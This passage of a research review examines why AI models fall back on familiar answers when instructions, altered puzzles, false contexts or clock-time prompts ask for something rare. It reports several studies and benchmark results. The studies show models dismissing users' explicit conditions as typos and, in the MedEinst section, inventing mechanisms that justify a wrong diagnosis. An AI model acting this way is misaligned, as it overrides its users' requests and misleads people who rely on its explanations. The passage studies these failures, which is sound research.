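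GPT-2 may have been copying instead of following an instruction. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the memorised answer about half the time. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential components raised the share of memorised answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. The competition may be spread across more components in newer models, or the method may miss it.

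In Rana's experiment, the last six of the model's 28 layers determined the outcome. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token's information separately, pushed towards the forbidden word, and attention pushed against it. When the ban failed, the push towards the word was stronger and the push against it was weaker. Rana then inserted the model's internal state from a run without the ban into the final layers of a run with the ban. Where the model had complied, this raised the word's probability by up to 38 points, so those layers carry the instruction's effect.

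*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested the idea of competition more directly in world action models, which control a robot by predicting both its movements and how the camera image will change. The models studied tended to repeat a task from training even when the instruction named a different object. On a set of familiar scenes with new goals, one model, OpenWAM, completed the new task 5.1 per cent of the time and the old one 80.9 per cent. Ordinary training data usually pairs each scene with only one goal, so a model can learn the right movements from the image and ignore the instruction.

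Ji and colleagues propose that the model attaches two "tags" to its internal representations of objects. A prior tag $P$ marks the object it usually picks, and an instruction tag $I$ marks the object that the instruction names. If the robot usually picks B but the instruction names A, the two representations are

$$x_A = v_A + I, \qquad x_B = v_B + P$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ represent the objects' appearance. If the instruction names B instead, $I$ moves to B and everything else stays the same. The researchers can therefore isolate $I$ by comparing the model's internal state under the two instructions.

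They then changed the tags without retraining the model, using tasks in which the robot had to pick up a particular object. Adding the instruction tag, multiplied by 32, raised the success rate from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent. Moving the prior tag from the usual object to the named one raised it to 50.8 per cent.

The first result is strong evidence that the model had registered the instruction but that the signal was too weak to control the robot. The second is less clear because the prior tag is always on the same object, so Ji and colleagues can't separate the tag from that object's appearance. Moving the tag also makes the named object look more like the usual one to the network, which may be why the robot reaches for it.

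Training can strengthen the instruction signal. Ji and colleagues added a side task in which the model had to predict which part of the image contained the named object. In one layer, this raised the average size of the instruction tag from 3.4 to 14.1. Success on all the new goals rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent, while success on the original tasks fell from 94.0 to 89.2 per cent. The robots learned from much narrower data than a chat assistant does, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over. But a language model could develop the same weakness if its training rarely required it to use an instruction.

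### Raters' preference for typical text

Training after pretraining may also strengthen defaults. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate responses prefer typical text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which the two responses answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. They measured how typical each response was by its probability under a base model, and fitted the formula

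$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness rating, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. However, equally correct responses can differ in quality. If typical responses are also clearer or better organised, raters have good reason to prefer them.

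Putting this rating into the standard solution for RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When two answers are equally useful, training multiplies the log-odds between them by $\gamma$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. This can turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed answer, which researchers call mode collapse.

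Raters' taste for typical responses could make models ignore instructions, but that depends on whether raters judge typicality with the instruction in mind. The prompt $x$ includes the instruction, and a Fortran program is a typical response to a request for Fortran. The table applies $\gamma = 2$ to the earlier example with a prior of 2 per cent and leaves out any reward for compliance.

| Raters' preference | Compliance with $s = 3$ | Compliance with $s = 6$ |
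|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29% | 89% |
| For text that is typical given the whole prompt | 14% | 99% |
| For text that is typical of the task, whatever the instruction | 1% | 14% |

In the second row, training strengthens whichever answer was already most likely, so the model follows a strong instruction more reliably. Only the third row describes a general pull towards defaults. *Verbalized Sampling* measured typicality given the whole prompt, so its result supports the second row more than the third.

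Mode collapse may have causes other than raters' taste. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty for moving away from the starting model can carry that model's imbalances into the final one, even if the ratings are accurate.

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after the remedy it proposes, which is to change the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and their probabilities. The most typical response to that request is a varied list, so the model is less likely to repeat the one joke it usually gives. The researchers scored variety from 0 to 100 by how much the responses differed in meaning. For jokes, the average score rose from 30.0 to 62.5, but simply asking for five jokes raised it to 58.8. For poems, the scores were 11.4 with the ordinary prompt, 18.3 with a plain list and 21.9 with probabilities.

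These tests covered open-ended tasks such as stories and simulated conversations, not tasks with explicit constraints. Someone who has asked for Fortran doesn't want five programs in different languages. The method could still help a user find out whether a model can produce a rare option, since that option may appear further down the list.

### Training that weakens or strengthens instructions

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether strengthening a default makes a model harder to instruct. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring individual choice and one favouring the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, and then told them to take the other. As training continued, the preferred side became the default on nearly every question, and the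 models followed the opposite instruction less often. This happened with instruction tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation, and also on topics outside the training data.

In most of these failures, the models had lost the ability to tell which answer matched the requested view, so this report classes them as inability rather than override. On a smaller set of questions, the models could identify the right answer but still gave the other one, which is much closer to an override. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally train an assistant on many kinds of request at once.

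Training can push a model towards following an instruction as easily as towards giving the conventional answer. In the formula for RLHF, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two answers adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the log-odds. With $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.2 adds 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. A slight preference among raters for the conventional answer therefore creates a strong default, while a slight preference for answers that meet the user's conditions makes compliance much more likely.

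Later training probably improves compliance overall. A base model may not answer a request at all, while the tuned models in Geng and colleagues' study usually followed a single constraint. That study didn't test the base versions of the same models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from tuning. Peng and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they improved compliance by rewarding it. Tuning also doesn't always narrow what a model produces. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make responses more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

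A model can also keep a strong default and still follow instructions against it. Dierking and colleagues took the copies of Llama 3.1 that had almost completely stopped following instructions against their default, and briefly trained them to identify which answer expressed which view. The copies' success at following instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while their defaults stayed largely the same. The identification questions were worded similarly to the instructions, which may have helped. In the log-odds model, this training greatly increased $s$ and left the prior roughly unchanged. Developers may therefore be able to make a model follow unusual requests without making its ordinary answers less conventional.

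## Reasoning that replaces the user's conditions with familiar ones

A reasoning model can restate an unusual instruction and check its answer against that instruction before replying, which should help it comply. But a long chain of steps also gives the model more chances to revert to the familiar answer.

In a famous medieval puzzle, a pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month, and each new pair starts breeding in its second month. The number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Jang and colleagues use a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. A reasoning model restated this condition correctly, but then reasoned its way back to the original puzzle and calculated a Fibonacci sequence.

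Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) give a similar example in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*. Alice knows that the next card will be red and has to guess its colour, so she will make exactly one correct guess. The model instead went back to the familiar problem of guessing cards from a full deck of 52.

### How ReasoningTrap measures rigidity

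Jang and colleagues built ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems, to measure rigidity. The set draws 34 problems from the AIME (an American school mathematics competition), 50 from MATH500 (a standard collection of mathematics problems) and 80 from well-known puzzles.

To create the mathematics problems, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a problem and its solution and asked for five versions with unusual conditions, each with a different solution and answer. Then o3-mini, a reasoning model, solved each version and judged whether it was valid, solvable and really different. One original asks for the probability that a runner wins exactly five of six races. In the altered version there is only one race, which the runner has already won, so the probability of winning exactly one is 1. The altered puzzles are also easier than the originals. In one, an infinite car park is only partly full,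 so the attendant can send a new car to any empty space.

A wrong answer is better evidence of rigidity if the model had registered the altered condition. GPT-4o-mini therefore reads the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judges whether they contain steps similar to the reference solution. The main score is the accuracy among responses that pass this check:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{condition registered})$$

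If 80 of 100 responses pass and 40 of those 80 are correct, the score is 50 per cent.

A second measure, the contamination ratio, is the share of a response's reasoning that follows the familiar problem instead of the altered one. Contamination below about 40 per cent made little difference to the score, but above that the score dropped sharply. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, contamination grew as the reasoning went on. This is consistent with a gradual return to the familiar problem, although a response that ends with the familiar answer will usually contain much of the familiar solution anyway.

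The written steps may also have little influence on the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* by deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time. (They use "rigidity" in a different sense, for answers that don't depend on the reasoning.) On school mathematics problems, a deletion changed the answer about 90% of the time for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, but about 5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to why R1 went wrong than to why Claude did.

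### Switching reasoning on

Some models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Others come in pairs, one without long reasoning and one with it, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The table shows percentage scores on the 80 puzzles. "Registered" is the score defined above, and "all" is ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Registered, no reasoning | Registered, reasoning | All, no reasoning | All, reasoning |
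|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.30 | 38.28 | 67.66 | 37.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.16 | 38.49 | 64.53 | 37.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.97 | 65.88 | 73.28 | 52.81 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.21 | 51.73 | 53.98 | 50.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.09 | 69.44 | 65.94 | 65.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 40.90 | 39.12 | 30.23 | 38.36 |

The two Qwen3 models lost about 30 points or more on both measures, and Claude lost 14 to 20. Gemini barely changed.

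The registered score probably exaggerates the harm from reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is given only the first 15 paragraphs of each response, which may include all of a short response but only the opening of a long one. A correct solution is more likely to pass when it is included in full, so the score favours models that answer directly. On ordinary accuracy, DeepSeek's loss shrinks from 14 points to 3, and QwQ-32B does better than the model it is paired with.

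The results on the mathematics problems are also more mixed than the registered scores suggest. Qwen3-32B's registered score fell from 45.1 to 33.3 per cent on the altered AIME problems, but Claude's fell by less than a point. Jang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models from the same family. On the same problems, the reasoning models had lower registered scores (56.6 and 53.3 per cent, against 59.1) but higher ordinary accuracy (52.2 and 48.9 per cent, against 45.8). Reasoning clearly made the Qwen3 models more rigid on these puzzles, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

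Some of the problems are also faulty, including three of the six sample mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print. One asks for all values of $x$ that satisfy

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

For one problem, the answer key gives 3 and −1, but at −1 the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined, so a model that reasons carefully enough to reject −1 is marked wrong. Another problem assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to nine letters, with $a$ to $f$ taking six consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$. The key says 1/36, but $(1 \cdot 5 \cdot 6 - 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4)/(7 \cdot 8 \cdot 9)$ is 1/84, which is smaller. The remaining problem asks for the least value of a sum, but the sum can always be made slightly smaller.

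When Lee and colleagues reused ReasoningTrap in January 2026, they removed near-duplicates and problems with ambiguous or ill-defined answers, leaving 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, solved 73 per cent of the remaining puzzles, while an older 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 solved 40 per cent. A reasoning model can therefore solve most of these puzzles, but some models still often fail after the cleaning, though not necessarily because of rigidity.

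### Three routes back to the familiar problem

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the reasoning that goes wrong.

**Interpretation overload** occurs when the model offers several readings of a plain condition and switches between them. In the rabbit problem, one reading might be that "infertile" applies only to the first month. The model's conclusions can then contradict one another.

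**Input distrust** means the model assumes a typo, a bad translation or another fault in the question. The model that dismissed "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" did this.

**Partial instruction attention** means the model uses only some of what the user wrote, typically the last or most noticeable part. One altered puzzle includes 12 coins, a balance scale and a rumour that one coin is heavier, followed by a statement that all the coins are identical. A model that ignores this statement will design a series of weighings to find the heavy coin.

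Not all of these patterns count as overrides. Input distrust requires the model to have registered the condition, but interpretation overload can be a misreading, and a model that never uses a condition may not have registered it. GPT-4o-mini's check removes some of these cases by looking for steps like those in the reference solution, but such steps are only indirect evidence that the model understood the condition.

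### Shorter reasoning and hints

If long reasoning leads the model back to the familiar problem, stopping it early might help. Jang and colleagues limited the number of reasoning tokens. When Qwen3-32B reached the limit, they inserted a sentence saying that time was short and made the model answer. In a separate test, they added one of three hints based on the three patterns. The hints told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. The table shows ordinary accuracy as a percentage.

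| Setting | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

The strictest limit raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems by 22 points but lowered it on the originals by 44. A developer would benefit from such a limit only if they knew in advance which problems were unusual. The hints helped less, but they lowered accuracy on the original sets by at most about 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

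Shorter reasoning doesn't help every model. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 26.5 per cent of the altered MATH500 problems at low reasoning effort and 38.5 per cent at high effort. Lee and colleagues tried stopping a model's reasoning when its internal state changed abruptly and its confidence in the next token was high. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning by about 65 per cent, but its accuracy on the cleaned mathematics problems fell from 48.1 to 33.1 per cent.

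Lee and colleagues had more success redirecting the model. When its internal state changed abruptly and reversed course, they inserted a reminder to check that the new direction was grounded in the text, or to try a simpler approach if the model seemed to be going in circles. This raised the same model's accuracy to 54.6 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by only about 2 points, no more than the variation between runs.

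### Is distrust of an odd condition reasonable?

Some changes to a puzzle are more likely to be mistakes than others. Suppose that for every person who deliberately alters a famous puzzle, ten alter it by mistake. If the only difference is a 4 in place of a 3, a mistake might be the better guess. But if deliberate changes are 1,000 times as likely as mistakes to produce the words "permanently infertile", the odds are 100 to 1 that the user meant them. These numbers are invented, but they show why frequent typing errors don't justify distrusting every unusual condition.

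Reasonable suspicion of typing errors doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures, at least in Qwen3-32B. The hints partly test this explanation, because ruling out typing errors should have prevented most of the failures if suspicion caused most of them. The best hint closed only about 30 per cent of the gap between the altered and original AIME problems, and 18 per cent for MATH500.

This isn't conclusive, because faulty answer keys and differences in difficulty also contribute to the gap. A hint could also help by drawing attention to the instructions, regardless of typing errors. Lee and colleagues tried the hint "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret", which doesn't mention errors. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the cleaned mathematics problems from 56.5 to 67.7 per cent, but made no real difference to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Qwen's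 accuracy on the unaltered AIME problems of 2025 also rose, from 70.7 to 76.0 per cent, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to unusual conditions.

When a model ignores a user's condition, it could be making a reasonable guess about what the user meant, or it could be following a habit and justifying it by mentioning a typing error. The first explanation is much less plausible if the user has already ruled out errors. When the user hasn't, researchers could distinguish the two by comparing conditions that look like mistakes with equally unusual ones that could hardly be accidental.

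### Changed rules in a simple game

Reasoning models can follow strange rules perfectly when the task is simple and the rules are clear. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) made up variations on a football penalty shoot-out. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. In one version a team scores by missing the net, in another the lowest score wins, and in a third the players shoot a net into a ball. Each of 14 models answered 100 questions under each set of rules.

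The two reasoning models, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, answered every question correctly under all seven sets of rules. The other 12 models also did well overall, but did worse when misses scored. Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 81 per cent correct under the normal rules to 48 per cent.

Albright and colleagues caution that errors don't establish a bias towards real-world rules, since a model can also be wrong by chance. But chance does not explain all of Gemma's errors. In a further test, the prompt included three solved examples, and Gemma's accuracy when misses scored was only 7 per cent. Guessing among the three possible results (a win for either team or a draw) would give about 33 per cent. When each team takes five shots, the team with more misses has fewer hits, so a model that uses the normal rules always names the wrong winner unless the teams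 draw. Gemma seems to have mostly used the normal rules.

The solved examples lowered R1's accuracy too, from 100 to 88 per cent when misses scored. Albright and colleagues drew this test's questions from the half that models had answered worst before, so the drop isn't good evidence that examples confuse models.

The perfect scores without examples are evidence against the idea that reasoning alone makes a model abandon unusual conditions. The shoot-out differs from ReasoningTrap in two ways that probably matter. Its prompt calls the game "absurd soccer", which gives the model little reason to treat the unusual conditions as a typing error. The task also requires only simple counting, whereas the rabbit puzzle resembles a text whose solution the model has seen many times.

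### Altered riddles and newer models

The models in *Absurd World* and the original ReasoningTrap study date from 2024 and 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions without the trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four people.

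Nine models answered each riddle ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also gave 100 adults six riddles each. To test memorisation, they showed the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked for the rest. The table shows five of the models.

| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals continued almost word for word |
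|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the nine models on the original riddles and worst on the altered ones. Across the models, 90.8 per cent of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely it reproduced the original multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to about 43 per cent. The log-odds model predicts this if memorisation strengthens the prior for the familiar answer.

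Models could have learned to look for a trick because almost every text that sounds like a riddle has one. Many of the altered versions also still end with "How is that possible?", which invites a clever answer, and the prompt contained no instruction to take the riddles literally. One could therefore object that looking for a trick is rational. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the content required one. People read the same misleading wording and usually gave the plain answer, which supports this reply.

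*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for 97 well-known logic puzzles that the researchers rewrote to make the answers obvious. Every model did much better on the originals. The researchers also made versions of 64 of the rewritten puzzles with a new setting. If a model solves a puzzle in the new setting but fails the version that resembles the famous text, the failure is more likely due to familiarity with the original.

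Altered riddles thus still misled some of the leading models of early 2026 when they could do little reasoning. It is less clear whether long reasoning would have helped. Fascendini and colleagues say they enabled no reasoning mode, but Basu and Chakraborty describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as always reasoning before it answers. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also does this, that might have contributed to its good result, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half of the altered riddles wrong. A proper comparison would give a current model the same riddles with reasoning on and off.

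### Familiar diagnoses

Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect, and it matters more in medicine than in riddles. In a 2025 study cited by Jang and colleagues, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote medical questions in which the usual pattern leads to the wrong answer. They found that language models, including OpenAI's o1, did worse than physicians.

*MedEinst* (2026) analyses how DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B fail when a case resembles a common diagnosis but contains evidence for another. Sometimes the model never mentions the key evidence. In other cases it mentions this evidence but settles on the most likely diagnosis without testing it properly. More advanced models such as GPT-5 may also invent a biological mechanism that makes the contrary evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

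The invented mechanisms resemble input distrust, although these errors don't count as overrides, since a symptom is not an instruction. In both cases, the model picks up a detail that rules out the familiar answer but produces a reason to keep that answer. More capable models may produce more convincing reasons, which is especially dangerous if a doctor relies on the explanation to check the diagnosis.

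### Mathematical skill and following constraints

A model can also solve a problem correctly but ignore the user's instructions about how to answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which measures how well models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models that reasoned better often followed instructions less well. Training on long chains of reasoning, or reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, often reduced compliance, especially when responses were long. Simple remedies restored some compliance, but the models then solved fewer problems. Limits on reasoning had a similar drawback in ReasoningTrap.

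Models follow instructions about the reasoning itself even less often. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions such as to reason in a particular language, in a set format or within a length limit. Even the best of the open models tested, which included versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, complied in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Compliance fell as the problems got harder.

These results suggest that reasoning can lead a model away from the user's constraints, but they provide little evidence about the role of popularity, since a model can exceed a length limit even when there is no famous alternative to follow. The effect also depends on the constraint. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered overall compliance. In individual cases, reasoning helped with formatting and exact wording but also led models to neglect simple constraints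 or add unrequested material.

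## How compliance changes as the requested option gets rarer

In the log-odds model, compliance falls as the requested option's prior probability falls. But three things can make a request "rare", and they need not affect compliance in the same way.

### Three kinds of rarity

| What is rare | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The option itself | An obscure programming language | A low prior, and perhaps too little knowledge to comply |
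| Any alternative to a dominant rival | A picture of a clock that doesn't show ten past ten | A low prior, even though the option is familiar |
| The request in this setting | Java-style names in a Python program | A weaker instruction, because the model has learned from few similar requests |

Suppose a model would choose the requested library 1 per cent of the time without the instruction. The log-odds model predicts the same compliance rate whether the other 99 per cent goes to one famous library or is split evenly among 99 obscure ones, because it uses only the prior of the requested option. With one famous rival, nearly all the failures would use that library, whereas with 99 obscure rivals the failures would be scattered among them, and few people would call them overrides.

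An unusual request probably changes the strength of the instruction, $s$, more than it changes the prior. If the prior is 10 per cent, lowering $s$ from 6 to 3 reduces compliance from 98 to 69 per cent.

### The predicted curve

The table shows how compliance changes as the requested option's prior probability shrinks. The middle column gives the results if the instruction always adds 6 to the log-odds. The last column gives them if the instruction guarantees compliance 80 per cent of the time and otherwise has no effect.

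| Prior of the requested option | Compliance with constant $s = 6$ | Compliance with a switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 80% |

With a constant $s$, each tenfold fall in a small prior lowers the log-odds of compliance by about 2.3 ($\ln 10$). Compliance barely changes at first, then falls sharply around a prior of 0.25 per cent, where the requested option and its rivals become equally likely. A study that compared options with priors of 50 and 10 per cent would find a difference of only two percentage points in compliance, even if the formula were exactly right. To observe the sharp fall, researchers need options that a model would choose only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts without the instruction. They have to estimate these priors from token probabilities because counting answers would take too long.

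Rana's test with forbidden words is too coarse to trace this curve because it groups together all cases where the forbidden word's prior probability is between 80 and 100 per cent, the range in which the two predictions differ most. Other graded evidence comes from experiments that measure something slightly different.

### Clocks that show ten past ten

Clock pictures are a good test of whether a model follows an instruction when one alternative is much more common. Any time is easy to specify, and anyone can check whether the picture shows it. Advertisements have shown watches at 10:10 for decades, and the photographs that image models learn from presumably do the same. Image models aren't language models, but they also take instructions in words.

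In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 image models on a commercial platform in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks. The 20 current models received four versions of the prompt. One gave no time, one gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, one described where the hands should point, and the last added a diagram of the three dials to that description. Eighteen of the 20 models could accept the diagram. Two AI models read the clocks without being given the prompt's request and agreed on 96 per cent of the dials.

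| Prompt | All three clocks correct | Dials correct | Dials at 10:10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No time | | | 74% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 43% | 25% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 46% | 22% |
| Words and a diagram | 75% | 83% | 5% |

When the requested times were written in digits, the models got 309 of 540 dials wrong, and 136 of those showed 10:10. So many errors would be unlikely to show the same time if the models were just bad at drawing hands. But more than half of the errors didn't show 10:10, so they weren't overrides. Some had the hour and minute hands swapped.

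It is also unclear whether the models could have met the request. MAI Image 2.5 got none of its nine pictures right when given the time in digits and all nine right when given the diagram, so it can draw hands in those positions. But copying angles from a drawing is easier than working them out from "6:50". Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* that four older models placed both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1 per cent of clocks. They then trained one of these models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to take the angles of the hands as numerical input, and its accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 per cent, depending on who or what read the clocks. The older models had apparently never learned to turn a written time into angles, so their failure is closer to inability than to override.

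In six pictures from Cazzaniga's pilot study, the model wrote the requested time on the dial, for instance in the date window, but left the hands at the default 10:10. It had therefore registered the requested time, even though it did not set the hands to match.

How often a model draws 10:10 unprompted only weakly predicts whether it will draw a different time on request, because models differ so much in how well they turn words into hand positions. With digits, the ten models with the strongest defaults got 22 of 90 pictures fully right, and the other ten got 39 of 90. But two GPT models account for 18 of those 39, and without them the second group does only slightly better than the first. Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 dials at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it drew every requested time correctly. Ideogram 4.5 put only 6 of 27 dials at 10:10 and got none of its nine pictures fully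 right.

### Common facts and statements that contradict them

Researchers have used facts to grade how strongly a familiar answer competes with the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They did this for nearly 63,000 combinations of country and false capital. They could count how often each name occurs in the training text of one model family, Pythia, because that text is public.

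The more common the country, the more often the models ignored the false statement and gave the real capital, which fits the idea that exposure strengthens the rival answer. More surprisingly, the models were more likely to accept Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, as a false capital than Beijing. If rare options were harder to follow, the better-known city should have been accepted more often. The models may associate Beijing too strongly with China to accept it as the capital of Poland, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

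In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models, including newer ones. They used general word frequencies to estimate how common each country is, then sorted the countries into ten equal groups. The table shows how often some of the models gave the memorised capital.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Commonest tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
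| Qwen3-4B | 2.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% |

Seventeen of the 31 models clearly relied more on memory for common countries, but the two largest Qwen3 models did not. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may recall even rare countries well, so that frequency no longer makes a difference. Alternatively, general word frequencies may not reflect these models' training data well.

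Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital with this prompt, so its rate could hardly fall further for rare countries. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question, the same model gave the memorised answer 95 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B is a better counterexample, because its rate stayed between about 9 and 16 per cent in all ten groups. For both models, the wording mattered far more than how common the country was.

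These experiments measure how often a model uses a statement in the prompt, not how often it complies. Nobody told the models to accept the false capital, so a model that answers "Warsaw" isn't ignoring an instruction. Some of the smaller models may not have used the statement's meaning at all. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed it to say that the capital is *not* London, and gave the models a choice between the two cities, Pythia-160M still preferred London 97 per cent of the time, probably because it was copying the city it had seen. By contrast, Pythia-12B's preference for the city in the prompt fell from 51 to 9 per cent.

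### What an explicit instruction changes

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the prior more directly. They asked models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names. For the three models whose token probabilities were available (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3), they recorded the probability each model gave to the tokens of its own answer. They then supplied a document, often with the answer altered. For every 10-point rise in the probability of its own answer, a model used the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

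Use of the document falls more gradually in ClashEval than a constant $s$ would suggest. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a model uses the document 80 per cent of the time when it gives its own answer a probability of 50 per cent. With a constant $s$, use of the document would fall from 97 to 31 per cent as that probability rose from 10 to 90 per cent. That is a drop of 66 points, compared with 36 for the steepest line in ClashEval. The comparison is rough because real questions have more than two possible answers.

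Refusing to follow a document can also be sensible. On a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, which is 30 milligrams, GPT-4o's own answer was 20. It accepted a document that gave the dose as 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave it as 300. Resistance to implausible information is useful in a medical assistant, even though it looks the same as a strong default in the statistics.

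Wu and colleagues compared a prompt that told GPT-4 to adhere strictly to the document with one that allowed it to use its judgement. With the strict prompt, the model used the document more, and its own confidence had less effect on whether it did.

Later models show this contrast more clearly. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) chose 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and divided them into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Each model first answered from memory, then answered again after reading one sentence that gave a different answer and was presented as a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often the models switched to the new answer.

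| Model | Obscure subjects | Middle group | Famous subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

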